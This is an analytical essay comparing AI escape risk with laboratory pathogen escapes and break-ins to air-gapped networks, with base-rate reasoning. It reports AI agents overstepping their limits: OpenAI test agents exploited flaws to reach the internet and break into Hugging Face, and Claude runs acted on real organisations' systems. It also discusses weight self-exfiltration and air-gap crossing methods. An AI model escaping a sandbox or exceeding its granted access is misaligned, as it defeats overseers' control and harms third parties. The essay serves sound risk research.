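# Do past containment failures understate or overstate the risk of AI escape?

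## What does it mean to judge AI escape by past containment failures?

AI containment, also called "boxing" or "confinement", is the use of physical, technical and procedural barriers to keep an artificial intelligence and the effects of its actions inside a defined space. In the simplest form of containment, engineers run a powerful system on a computer with no network connection and let it only exchange text with one or two people. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) states the aim more exactly for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking. The people containing it have to stop it from tampering with its surroundings without permission and make sure that what they observe of it during testing is genuine.

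Nobody has decades of records on how well barriers around AI systems hold, but other institutions have such records for other dangers. Laboratories keep pathogens behind gloves, filters and airlocks, yet pathogens have escaped. Militaries and industrial plants keep some of their computers behind an air gap, meaning the computers have no connection to outside networks, yet attackers have got in. Writers on AI risk cite both histories as evidence about AI, but they disagree over whether the histories understate or overstate the danger.

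### The box and its critics

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a thorough way to confine an AI. A metal cage that blocks radio signals stands in a concrete bunker, with explosives around it that a gatekeeper can set off. The AI controls no moving parts and can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", because a wider choice of answers would give it more ways to manipulate the reader or pass a hidden message.

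In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided methods of controlling a very capable AI into two kinds. Capability control limits what the AI can do, while motivation selection shapes its goals so that it would do no harm even if it could. Boxing is a form of capability control. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists the others: incentives to cooperate, "stunting" (deliberately weakening the system or limiting its information), and "tripwires" (tests that shut the system down if it crosses a boundary).

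Bostrom expected the "boxes" built to confine an AI to be imperfect. An AI on a computer with no antenna might still send radio signals by moving electrons around inside the processor. Few readers would have thought of that before someone pointed it out, according to an account of the chapter by IEET, a technology-ethics institute. A clever enough AI might also persuade the person who reads its answers to help it escape. Bostrom also expected developers to lose patience with tripwires that kept halting their work.

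Other critics think boxing an AI is self-defeating. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that a computer under a dozen metres of concrete would hurt nobody, but adds that it would cure no diseases either. On this view, anyone who builds what the AI designs without fully understanding it is acting for the AI, so a box loose enough to be useful is already unsafe. The Oxford paper offers a partial answer, which is that a well-made physical box would leave persuasion as the only way out, and closing the other routes is still worth something. That seems right as far as it goes, but it leaves open how often such a box would fail.

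Theory gives little help in estimating how often AI systems will escape. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reports a consensus among researchers that no one can maintain confinement successfully. It cites a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that containing a program requires determining whether running it would harm people, and that no algorithm can do this for every possible program and input. The proof doesn't rule out that engineers may be able to contain a particular model in a particular environment, and it doesn't provide a failure rate.

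The early experiments were role-playing games. In the AI Box Experiment, one person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, and they argue over text chat until the gatekeeper agrees to release the AI or time runs out. According to LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, Yudkowsky played the AI five times and Justin Corwin 26 times, and both won many of their games but not all. According to the Oxford paper, Yudkowsky won three of his five. He never published the conversations. The games show that one person can persuade another to open a pretend box for stakes of a few dollars, but it is hard to conclude much more from them.

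### The inference from precedent

Unlike the games, laboratories and isolated networks have real barriers, real staff and years of operation. The comparison became more common after July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. (An agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking many actions with tools such as a command line.) Security researchers began to call this kind of failure an AI "lab leak", according to IBTimes UK's *AI 'Lab Leaks' Could Be Harder to Contain Than COVID*.

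Spelled out, the argument from precedent runs like this:

1. Careful institutions, with trained staff and strong reasons to succeed, have failed to contain things simpler than an AI.
2. People and organisations of much the same kind run the containment of AI.
3. So AI will get out at least as often as the simpler things did.

Most writers give a shorter version of the argument. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* is a reply to a paper from the think tank RAND, which had put some hope in existing safeguards such as air gaps. The reply cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that reached isolated machines in Iran's nuclear programme, and argues that if human intelligence has already beaten these safeguards, nobody should expect them to hold a superintelligence by default. *You can't just unplug superintelligence* cites self-copying programs from the Morris worm of 1988 onwards,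 and concludes that switching machines off achieves little once code has spread.

Stuxnet proves that an air gap can fail, but we can't calculate a failure rate from it without knowing how many air gaps held in the same year. We would need that rate to claim that AI will escape "at least as often" as past containment failed.

The claim that similar people run AI containment is also doubtful, and it may lead us to underestimate the risk. *Biorisk is an unhelpful analogy for AI risk* notes that scientists who handle pathogens follow safety rules because their own health is at stake, and that decades of effort have greatly reduced the rate of laboratory accidents. An engineer who leaves a network connection open does not face the same risk to their health. When the essay appeared, AI developers also had no agreed standards for building risky systems and no body to which they could report an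 incident. If the essay is right, AI containment could fail more often than laboratory containment, even before considering the AI's intelligence.

But the main disagreement is over the words "at least", which are justified only if the differences between an AI and a germ, taken together, don't make escape rarer. People who think history understates the risk point out that an AI can look for a way out, which no germ can do. People who think history overstates it answer that operators can log an AI's commands, watch it while it works and restart it from a clean copy, and that no microbiologist can do this with a virus. Both camps can agree that careful institutions fail and that AI companies are no more careful than laboratories, but they disagree about what the rate of past escapes implies about the rate for AI.

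### Base rates and what to count them over

A base rate is how often an event has happened per unit of opportunity, also called a unit of exposure. Forecasters use it as a starting estimate for a new case, then adjust for whatever makes that case different. The unit might be a year of one laboratory's work, a year of one licence to handle a pathogen, or one AI run, meaning one attempt by one agent at one task. The same record can look alarming or negligible depending on which unit is used.

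Two disclosures from the summer of 2026 each give a figure that could be read as the rate at which AI escapes per run. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations, or about one in 23,500. According to IBTimes UK, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that agents had overstepped their remit and acted on the open internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly two thousand, and the organisations were counting different behaviour in different tests.

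Anthropic's rate depends on whether we count runs or incidents. Four of the six runs hit the same organisation, so the company counts three incidents, which halves the rate. All six runs also resulted from one misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm about whether the test machines could reach the internet. Statisticians call this a common-cause failure, and failures that share a cause are not independent evidence.

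The risk of escape across a whole industry also depends on both the escape rate per run and the number of runs. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025), which proposes keeping many AIs in separate boxes, lists as a drawback that more boxes mean a greater chance of at least one escape. If each of *n* runs has an independent chance *p* of escape, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-thousand chance per run, the chance of at least one escape in a thousand runs is 63%.

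### Four events that share the name "escape"

A breach is any failure of a containment barrier, and an escape is a breach after which the contained thing is present or acting outside. This definition is clear enough for a virus, but for an AI it covers several different events, which press coverage tends to conflate. The full headline of Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) includes the phrase "breaking out of the test lab", which could describe nearly any of them.

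A model consists of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and these sit on the developer's servers. The agent's commands run in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment with no free access to other systems. When an agent **leaves its sandbox**, its commands take effect on machines that were supposed to be out of reach, perhaps elsewhere in the same company, while the model itself stays on the same servers.

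**Acting on outside systems** is a further event, in which the model's commands read or change something on a stranger's computer. This can happen without any plan to escape. Anthropic's models did it through a connection that people had left open, after being told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Anthropic found no case in which Claude deliberately tried to escape.

**Copying the weights out** is different again, because whoever holds a copy can run the model. *…but have the weights left the server?*, a blog post about the OpenAI incident, demanded proof that the agents had not left a copy of themselves running on somebody else's machine, though it conceded that such a copy did not seem all that likely. A commenter on LessWrong replied that nothing in the public record suggested a breach of OpenAI's weights.

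The gravest of these events is **running beyond recall**, where a model operates and its developer has no means of shutting it down. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher whose essay is excerpted in *Linkpost for Jan Leike on self-exfiltration*, suggests as a rule of thumb that developers control a model if it is running on their own servers. If it is running on someone else's, they depend on an owner who may not respond. Leike thinks a leak of the weights is probably impossible to reverse because copies are so easy to make and hide. If so, copying and running beyond recall are close together, but they are still separate events, because a stolen file does nothing unless it is run. An AI might also escape oversight without leaving the developer's network. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) lists "persistent rogue internal deployment", in which a model keeps running on that network without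 authorisation, as a separate danger from a model that copies itself out.

The rate of one of these events shouldn't be used as the rate of another. In six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, the model acted on outside systems, but it never copied itself out. The rate of about one in 23,500 is therefore not the chance that a model steals its own weights. The absence of self-copying in those six runs is also little reassurance, because none of the models was trying to copy itself.

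### Splitting the rate into parts

Earlier risk models tend to treat escape as a single event. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), for example, "AI escapes containment" is one point in a larger tree of causes. A comparison with germs needs that point opened up, because an AI resembles a germ in some respects and differs sharply in others. The following formula is a bookkeeping device made for this comparison, with no standing in the literature:

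*escape rate = (openings left by people + openings made by the occupant) × chance that an opening is used × chance that the escape is not stopped*

An opening is a gap in containment that makes escape possible, and the occupant is whatever the barrier is meant to contain. Openings have to be counted per unit of exposure, such as a laboratory-year or a run, and the result is expressed per the same unit.

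Safety officers routinely deal with **openings left by people**. For example, a laboratory worker puts on a glove without noticing a tear. Anthropic and its testing partner each misunderstood what the other had set up, and the test machines kept a live internet connection.

**Openings made by the occupant** hardly exist for a microbe, which cannot tamper with its container. The closest laboratory equivalent is an infected animal that bites through its handler's glove. AI agents can do far more. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's agents found previously unknown flaws in a service inside their test environment and used them to reach the internet. Much of the argument that past failures understate the risk depends on such openings.

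**The chance that an opening is used** accounts for the many openings that lead to no escape. A torn glove may let no infection in if the skin beneath it is unbroken. In five of Anthropic's six runs, Claude turned to the real internet only after it had trouble reaching the simulated target, so it might not have used the connection if the puzzle had been easier. The chance is an average over openings that the occupant makes and openings that it doesn't. It will be much higher for those the occupant makes, because an agent that works its way through a barrier usually intends to go through.

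**The chance that the escape is not stopped** is the factor that most supports the view that history overstates the risk. A laboratory worker who falls ill may report the fever and go into isolation before infecting anyone else. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet against the rules, but the alert that led the company to shut down the test runs came only on 19 July, about a week after the agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. Whether that escape was stopped depends on which event counts as the escape. OpenAI acted too late to keep its agents off other people's systems, but nothing it has disclosed suggests that it lost control of the model weights.

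## How often do pathogens get out of laboratories?

Nobody keeps a worldwide count of laboratory accidents. The evidence comes from lists researchers have compiled from journal articles and news stories, and from a few governments that require laboratories to report them. The lists show what kinds of failure happen, but we can't calculate a rate from them because nobody knows how many laboratories worked through the same years without an incident. We can calculate one from the government data, but it varies more than a hundredfold depending on whether we count reports, exposed workers or infections.

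### Lists of known events

*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 events, each involving a pathogen that could serve as a biological weapon or that needs similar safeguards. The list starts in 1975, the year the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, and modern laboratory safety practice dates from about the same time. Manheim and Lewis worked through existing reviews, government documents, books and press reports and followed up the events each one mentioned, rather than searching systematically.

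The 71 entries cover very different kinds of event. Six concern deliberate use of a pathogen or alleged tests on people, including the American anthrax letters of 2001. Two entries from 2004 record no exposure. The 1977 influenza epidemic, which infected millions and almost certainly resulted from human action, is one entry, and so is a student's exposure when a flask broke in Mississippi. Manheim and Lewis say they left out the frequent laboratory cases of brucellosis, a bacterial disease of livestock that people can catch, but ten of their entries involve the bacteria that cause it.

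The events are also unevenly spread over time, with 28 of the 71 falling in the years 2003 to 2006. American research on possible weapons agents grew quickly after 2001, which may explain some of the cluster. But those are also the years for which a now-defunct group called the Sunshine Project requested unpublished records from universities. Dividing 71 events by 42 years gives 1.7 a year, but that rate probably depends as much on who looked for records as on how often containment failed.

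In *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (2023), Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues searched more methodically, using set search terms in a medical database and several accident registers. They excluded reports of exposure without infection and found 309 laboratory-acquired infections, eight of them fatal. Half of the infections were with a single type of *Salmonella*, and 109 of those came from one outbreak among American students and laboratory staff.

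Blacksell and colleagues also found 16 escapes, and in 12 of them the pathogen passed the laboratory's outer barrier. Most of the 12 did little recorded harm to people, though the review gives no case count for several. It reports more than one human case for only three: SARS in Beijing in 2004 (11 cases), polio in India (eight or ten) and brucellosis around a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China (10,528). The average number of cases per escape would depend almost entirely on Lanzhou.

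### Rates from compulsory reporting

Canada has the data to calculate a rate of reported incidents, because laboratories there need a licence to work with human pathogens above the lowest risk group, and licence holders must report incidents to the Public Health Agency of Canada. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) lists 185 reports and 1,052 active licences. Of those reports, 102 involved possible contact with a pathogen or toxin. Investigation ruled out 31, leaving 71 confirmed exposure incidents that affected 132 people. One incident led to a confirmed infection, with the common bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, and two led to suspected infections.

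| What we count (Canada, 2024) | Number | Per 1,000 licences |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 185 | 176 |
| Reported exposures, before investigation | 102 | 97 |
| Confirmed exposure incidents | 71 | 67.5 |
| Confirmed or suspected infections | 3 | 2.9 |
| Confirmed infections | 1 | 0.95 |

All the rows cover the same laboratories in the same year, yet the rate in the top row is 185 times the rate in the bottom row. The top row also includes reports that are not breaches. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) explains that laboratories must also notify the agency of planned changes that could affect containment. Many of the other reports concern a laboratory that discovered it had a pathogen it was not licensed to hold.

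One infection is too few to base a rate on, but the Canadian system has run since 2016. Its yearly figures to 2024 add up to 507 exposure incidents and 14 confirmed infections over 8,904 licence-years. That is 57 exposure incidents and 1.6 confirmed infections per 1,000 licences a year, or 3.7 infections if we include suspected ones. With only 14 confirmed infections, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the confirmed rate between about 0.9 and 2.6. The exposure rate ranged from a low of 38 per 1,000 in 2022 to a high of 95 in 2018.

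A licence is a crude unit of exposure because it might cover a small company or a busy hospital laboratory, and Tran and colleagues had no data on how many people worked under each one. In 2024, private companies held about half of all licences and had 11.5 exposure incidents per 1,000 licences, compared with 262 for government public health laboratories. The gap may be partly due to differences in the amount and kind of work done under each licence, and partly to how readily each sector reports incidents.

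The United States has a narrower system, the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with a list of especially dangerous agents, such as those that cause anthrax and Ebola. In 2024 it received 273 reports of a "release", a term that covers both a worker's exposure and any release beyond the primary containment barriers. Only 83 of the reports came from the 230 organisations registered with the program, or 361 per 1,000 organisations. The other 190 came from unregistered laboratories, such as a hospital laboratory that opens a patient's sample on an ordinary bench and learns afterwards what was in it. Dividing all 273 reports by the 230 registered organisations would therefore overstate their rate, giving more than one release each per year.

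### From exposure to infection

Most exposures do not lead to infection. In Canada, 14 of the 507 exposure incidents (2.8%) led to a confirmed infection, and including suspected infections raises the share to 6.5%. Manheim and Lewis estimate that about 1% of the possible releases reported in the United States lead to infection.

More recent American figures are lower still. The program received 193 release reports in 2018, none of which led to illness, according to a government record published by the campaign group Judicial Watch. The Federal Select Agent Program (2022) reported 158 releases and one sick worker for 2020, and its 2023 annual report listed 215 releases and one sick worker. Including 2024, when nobody fell ill, the total is two illnesses in 839 reports, or about one in 420. Part of the difference is that the recent American figures count illness, whereas the 1% includes people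 whose blood tests showed antibodies to a pathogen but who never felt sick.

The risk of infection also depends on how the pathogen reaches the person. Tran, Abalos and colleagues (2026), in *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*, examined all 1,058 people affected by the Canadian incidents between 2016 and 2024. They classed 36 as infected, including suspected cases and people with new antibodies. Of the 663 people who may have inhaled a pathogen, six (0.9%) were classed as infected, compared with six of the 133 (4.5%) exposed through needles and other sharp objects and seven of the 12 exposed by swallowing. The figure for swallowing is probably inflated, because a laboratory is unlikely to find out that someone swallowed a bacterium unless the person becomes ill.

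Preventive treatment probably lowers these percentages. Among people who escaped infection, 30% took preventive drugs within a week of the exposure, compared with 11% of those who were infected. This was not a controlled trial, and the two groups differed in other ways. Still, a worker can take antibiotics after tearing a glove only if they notice the tear, so the Canadian percentages mostly describe exposures that someone noticed in time to act.

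### From infection to spread outside

Spread beyond the laboratory is the rarest step and the hardest to measure. Since it began in 2003, the Federal Select Agent Program has reported no known illnesses among the general public from work with listed agents in regulated laboratories, and no known deaths among laboratory workers. The program exempts some weakened strains, so its statement can leave out a death like that of the University of Chicago researcher who died of plague in 2009 and is on Manheim and Lewis's list.

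The true rate can be above zero even when the count is zero. The program had at least 225 registered organisations in each of the ten years to 2024, or at least 2,250 organisation-years in total. When an event hasn't happened in *n* independent trials, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval at 3/*n*, which here is about 1.3 per 1,000 organisations a year. The true rate could be far lower, but ten years without an event aren't enough to establish that.

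Klotz (2019) gives an indirect estimate in *Human error in high-biocontainment labs*, which argues that research on bird flu strains that spread between mammals is too dangerous. Klotz counts a release into the community whenever a worker goes home with an infection that nobody has detected or reported. The article's *Supplementary material* (2019) gives six such infections over seven years in about 200 American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels. That is 4.3 per 1,000 laboratory-years. Klotz also cites an estimate that ten laboratories working on such flu strains would have a 20% chance of at least one release in ten years. If the laboratories and years are independent, this implies about 2.2 releases per 1,000 laboratory-years.

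Both figures are close to the Canadian rate of 1.6 to 3.7 infections per 1,000 licences. They are closer than one would expect, since most Canadian licences cover milder pathogens and the unit is different. Klotz also reports that a separate set of American incident reports gives a risk of release five to ten times higher. A few infections per thousand laboratories a year seems a fair reading of the better-documented records, though the real number is quite possibly higher.

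People disagree about whether an infected worker who goes home counts as an escape. Sam Telford, commenting under Klotz's supplement, objected that few of the infections it describes spread directly between people. Someone with tularaemia, a bacterial disease, may be seriously ill but hardly ever infects others. Telford's objection seems right for the listed cases. Klotz replies, in effect, that after the same lapse with a transmissible flu virus, the infection could spread beyond the worker. Both can be right if we treat the figure as the rate at which infected people leave the building, and estimate the chance of further spread separately for each pathogen.

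### Why the record runs low

Almost everyone involved in a laboratory accident has a reason to keep quiet about it. Manheim and Lewis point out that workers expect blame even when they took every precaution, laboratories fear losing money, and governments fear for their reputation. Military secrecy makes underreporting worse. Researchers who later reviewed medical records from the American biological weapons programme found 423 infections between 1943 and 1969, which the Army had kept classified at the time.

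Academic journals miss most incidents. Manheim and Lewis report that a 2019 review of the medical literature, by Su and colleagues, contained only three of their 71 events. The review covered infections in American workplaces between 2006 and 2015, and only about two dozen of the 71 events fit that place and period, so the overlap is closer to one in eight. Even so, a rate estimated from journal articles alone would be far too low.

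The best evidence of how many infections go unreported comes from an anonymous survey of Belgian laboratory staff about the years 2007 to 2012. According to Manheim and Lewis, only three laboratory-acquired infections there had become public, and the survey found another 74 to 95, or 25 to 32 unreported infections for each public one. This ratio shouldn't be applied to Canada, where reporting is compulsory and people generally face questions if they delay. It is much better suited to a list built from public reports, such as Blacksell and colleagues' 309 infections, of which 238 were in the United States. American laboratories are unlikely to account for three-quarters of the world's infections, so most of the cases missing from that list are probably elsewhere.

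The rules also leave gaps. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, no overarching American law with enforceable penalties goes beyond the Select Agent Program, and federal policy generally doesn't cover privately funded research. Even within the program, some breaches don't have to be reported. Klotz notes that a worker in a sealed suit who drops a container of virus in a top-level laboratory doesn't have to report it if the suit and the ventilation held. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, asks for reports of every spill, but only in work with genetically engineered material.

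Other infections go unreported because nobody knows they happened. Klotz describes eleven undetected or unreported infections in the NIH's files, and in eight of them neither the worker nor the institution knew how the infection happened. In one case, a routine blood test showed that three workers had high levels of antibodies to Q fever, a disease caught mainly from livestock. None of them remembered an accident or had felt ill. In another, a student grazed a finger with a needle while handling infected mice, saw no blood and told nobody until a fever and a rash appeared days later.

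In Canada, too, some infections occur without anyone noticing an exposure. Tran and colleagues could not establish the route of exposure for 31% of the people who were infected, compared with 10% of those who stayed well. Multiplying the number of recorded exposures by the chance of infection will therefore miss some infections.

### What can make it run high

The same records can exaggerate the danger, mainly when readers treat exposures as escapes. The Canadian definition of exposure includes being close to infectious material in a way that may result in infection, so several people in a room can count as affected because a colleague opened a culture plate on the bench. Balbontin and colleagues found that laboratories rated 84% of exposure incidents between 2016 and 2022 as negligible or minor, two as major, and none as catastrophic. The laboratories were rating their own incidents, but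 the rarity of illness supports their ratings.

Some entries on Manheim and Lewis's list have the same problem. In 2004 and 2005, a supplier of test kits mistakenly sent a dangerous old influenza strain to thousands of laboratories around the world. This serious containment failure belongs on a list of failures, but it shouldn't be counted as an outbreak because nobody became infected.

Better reporting can also look like worsening safety. The American program received 273 release reports in 2024, up from 158 in 2020, while illnesses fell from one to none. Canada's exposure rate has risen since 2022, and Tran and colleagues suggest that laboratories' growing familiarity with the reporting system may be one reason. Published case reports have a different bias, because journals and newspapers prefer dramatic cases, so the 2.6% death rate among the infections Blacksell and colleagues counted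 is probably too high.

*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the think tank GovAI, describes laboratory accidents as frequent but usually of little consequence, and the data support this. Under-reporting makes the rate of infection look too low, while counting harmless exposures makes the rate of serious escapes look too high. These errors don't cancel, because they apply to different quantities. A forecaster who treats "67.5 per 1,000" as the rate of escape will overestimate that rate by a large factor. Relying on the handful of published outbreaks probably leads to underestimating how often the barriers fail, and perhaps how often outbreaks start in laboratories, since a laboratory may not know that it was the source.

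### How much of it is human error

Most of these records blame people more often than equipment, but they measure blame in different ways.

| Record | Share put down to people | How it was measured |
|---|---|---|
| Klotz, US Select Agent reports, 2009–2015 | 79.3% of 749 incidents | Counted whole categories of incident, such as spills and needle sticks, as human error |
| Klotz, NIH reports, 2004–2017 | 67.2% of 128 incidents | Classified incidents from detailed reports |
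| Blacksell and colleagues, 2000–2021 | 69.3% of 309 infections | Known or suspected breach of safety procedure |
| Tran and colleagues, Canada, 2024 | 62% of 71 exposure incidents | Laboratories selected "human factors", often alongside other causes |
| Balbontin and colleagues, Canada, 2016–2022 | 21% of 863 causes cited | "Human factors" as a share of all causes selected |

The two Canadian rows differ mostly in how the percentages are calculated. Laboratories in 2024 named an average of 2.35 causes per incident, so human factors appeared in 62% of incidents but made up 26% of all causes named. In 2018 the agency also added specific examples of human factors to the reporting form, which Balbontin and colleagues think may explain why human factors rose from about 10% of citations at the start to about 25% in later years.

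The share of incidents attributed to human error also depends on how far back an investigator traces the causes. Klotz counts a needle slip as human error, but also observes that a blunt plastic needle would work just as well for moving liquid between containers, so whoever chose the sharp one contributed to the accident. Canadian laboratories could attribute the same event to a bad written procedure (a cause in 38% of the 2024 incidents), poor training (32%) or weak management (28%). People are responsible for these too, so a broad enough definition would make nearly every incident human error and the percentage uninformative.

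Klotz concludes from the figures that human error is mostly independent of the pathogen and the biosafety level, so no amount of engineering will prevent releases. The Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier, who created some of the flu strains that worry Klotz, has argued that his laboratory's design and procedures should reduce such errors. For example, his staff work in pairs when handling animals. Klotz calls that a good idea but doubts that such measures can eliminate releases.

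The percentages can't settle this argument because they measure the share of incidents caused by human error, not how often incidents happen. If a laboratory buys better equipment and halves its mechanical failures, human error accounts for a larger share of incidents even though nobody has become more careless. Two laboratories could both attribute 70% of their incidents to human error while one has twenty times as many incidents as the other, which is about the gap between Canadian companies and public health laboratories. Klotz is right that good equipment doesn't eliminate human error, but the data don't show that people make errors at the same rate everywhere.

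### Which part of the rate should carry over

Laboratory infection rates reflect both how often people make containment mistakes and what the pathogen does afterwards. Only the rate of human error could plausibly apply to other institutions. Whether a bacterium on a fingertip causes an infection depends on the dose, the route, the worker's immune system and how soon the worker gets antibiotics. These factors don't help estimate how often a network connection left open will lead to an AI escape. Canada's rate of 1.6 infections per 1,000 licences would therefore be a bad starting point for estimating risks that don't involve pathogens. The rate of exposure incidents is better because it is a more direct measure of how often people make mistakes.

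Only some human errors in laboratories are relevant to AI containment. Human factors played a part in 44 of the Canadian incidents in 2024, or 42 per 1,000 licences, but many of those were probably slips of the hand. Klotz classes 68% of the human errors in the NIH reports as errors of skill, mainly needle sticks, spills and dropped containers. People who supervise software don't have accidents of that kind, although mistyping a setting may be loosely similar. Another 25% were failures to follow rules, and 3% came from lack of knowledge or poor judgement. These last two groups make up about a fifth of all incidents in the NIH reports, and they are the most likely to recur in any organisation with procedures and deadlines.

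In the clearest examples, people were wrong about what was dangerous. Laboratories often kill a pathogen so that staff can study it under lighter precautions, and sometimes this fails. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found 21 such incidents between 2003 and 2015, 11 of which the Select Agent Program had not initially identified. In the worst, staff at a Defense Department laboratory sent live anthrax to almost 200 laboratories over 12 years, believing it was dead. Anthropic's misunderstanding with its testing partner about internet access was a similar mistake.

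Mistakes like this lead to common-cause failures. A false belief about a barrier affects every shipment or every run until someone checks, whereas a torn glove usually endangers one person once. An average rate per laboratory doesn't show this difference. When an institution repeats the same operation many thousands of times, how long such a mistake goes unnoticed matters more than how often someone makes one.

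## What do break-ins to isolated computer networks say about an AI held inside one?

Break-ins to isolated computer networks may be a better guide than laboratory accidents to an AI that looks for an exit, because they involve people trying to defeat the containment, while microbes make no attempt to get out. These networks sit behind an air gap, so anything that enters or leaves has to be carried by hand, usually on a disc or a USB drive. Attackers have still reached some of the most closely guarded networks in the world. But an AI on the inside differs from an attacker on the outside in some ways that raise an estimate of its chances and others that lower it.

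### The known break-ins

The most famous case is Stuxnet, a computer worm (a program that copies itself from one machine to the next) that damaged equipment in Iran's nuclear programme. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted making it. Its makers seem to have started work by 2005, and it reached the Natanz nuclear plant in 2009. Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* recounts that it travelled on USB drives and could run without anyone launching it. By the time security researchers discovered it in June 2010, it had also spread to computers outside Iran, so its makers had failed to contain it.

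In 2008, someone at an American base in the Middle East plugged an infected USB drive into a laptop attached to US Central Command. The worm on it, Agent.BTZ, spread unnoticed to classified and unclassified systems, and the Pentagon spent nearly 14 months clearing it out. Many analysts blame Russia for the attack. It is unclear how long the worm went undetected, because public accounts don't establish when the drive was plugged in.

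The fullest survey, by the security company ESET (2021), compared the 17 toolkits then known that attackers had built to cross air gaps. The toolkits span 15 years, and all of them used USB drives to carry data across. ESET attributes them all to "advanced persistent threats", skilled and patient groups that usually work for a government, although experts still dispute who made some of them, including Agent.BTZ. All were built for spying, and at least one could also carry out sabotage. Several were in use for many years before anyone exposed them.

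Later cases mostly look similar. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes how a group that ESET could not tie to any country attacked a European Union government body between May 2022 and March 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks* reports a North Korean campaign, discovered in December 2025, in which removable drives carried both the infection and the attackers' commands.

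A case in Japan may have involved no deliberate attack. Staff at an army headquarters used an infected USB drive from April 2024 until February 2025. A service member had brought it in against the rules, according to Jiji Press' *Malware-Infected USB Brought in by GSDF Member*. Staff had also skipped a virus check required at every use, according to 三村 (2026), in *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明 正規調達を経ず機密系システムで使用、入手経路は特定できず*. They discovered the problem only when a computer ran slowly. The defence ministry said the malware copied itself but sent nothing out, according to Cluley (2026), in *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks*. Leaked army documents tied the malware to a Chinese hacking group, but online shops were selling drives with the same infection to anyone, so perhaps nobody was targeting the army.

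The longest intrusion needed no USB drive. Mitchell (2026), in *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016*, describes how a China-linked group spent nearly ten years inside a large organisation's network. The part it was after had no direct internet connection, but it was not strictly air-gapped, because other servers linked it to machines that were online. The group worked its way along that chain. The intruders also replaced the programs that check who may log in. Resetting passwords did little good after that, because the intruders controlled the software that checked them (The Hacker News, 2026).

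None of these attackers is known to have used the exotic methods that Bostrom worried an AI might use, such as sending radio signals from its own processor. Such methods are physically possible. In 1943, engineers at Bell Labs picked up stray signals from an American army cipher centre across the street and recovered about three-quarters of its messages. Researchers have since demonstrated many other ways to send data across an air gap, but ESET found no publicly analysed attack that used one. This is somewhat reassuring about an AI on a disconnected computer, but attackers who can rely on people to carry USB drives have little reason to try anything harder.

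### Why these cases give no rate

ESET's survey counts toolkits, and a single toolkit might have got into a hundred networks or none, so the survey doesn't give the number of break-ins. It also doesn't give the number of networks that attackers could have broken into. ESET knows three of the 17 toolkits only from leaked documents and has never found a copy of any of the three in use.

Nobody knows how many isolated networks exist either. If there were 100,000 throughout the 15 years and each toolkit got into one, that would be 17 break-ins in 1.5 million network-years, or about 0.01 per 1,000 networks a year. If there were only 1,000 and each toolkit got into 100, the rate would be 113 per 1,000 a year, ten thousand times higher. These figures are invented, but both pairs are consistent with the survey.

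The published cases are also nearly all successes. If a guard confiscates an infected drive, or a clerk throws it away, a security firm may have nothing to write about. The published cases would therefore look much the same whether determined attackers succeed nine times in ten or once in fifty.

The attackers also chose their targets. In TechFinitive's *GoldenJackal attacks prove that air-gapped security still isn’t enough*, ESET researcher Matías Porolli says that breaking into an air-gapped network takes far more resources than breaking into a connected one, which is why only advanced groups have built tools for it. Such groups look for the weakest way in. The security firm Trend Micro watched one of them move from a military hospital to the military's isolated network. Most isolated networks probably never attract an opponent like this, so the chance of a break-in this year could be tiny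 for an average network but high for one that a government has decided to enter. The second figure would be more useful for an AI that is trying to get out, but we would need the missing records of failed break-ins to calculate it.

Undiscovered break-ins bias the count the other way. Security firms find new malware largely through reports that their software sends back from customers' machines, and a machine behind an air gap sends none. ESET calls this a blind spot. Even on ordinary networks, spies go undetected for a median of 122 days, according to figures from the security firm Mandiant cited in Centrum.cz's *Čínští hackeři pronikli do sítě bez přístupu k internetu*. The intruders in the ten-year case went undetected for about thirty times as long. A count made in 2021 would have missed them, although they had already been inside for five years. Recent years will always look safer than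 they were, because many of their break-ins have not yet been discovered.

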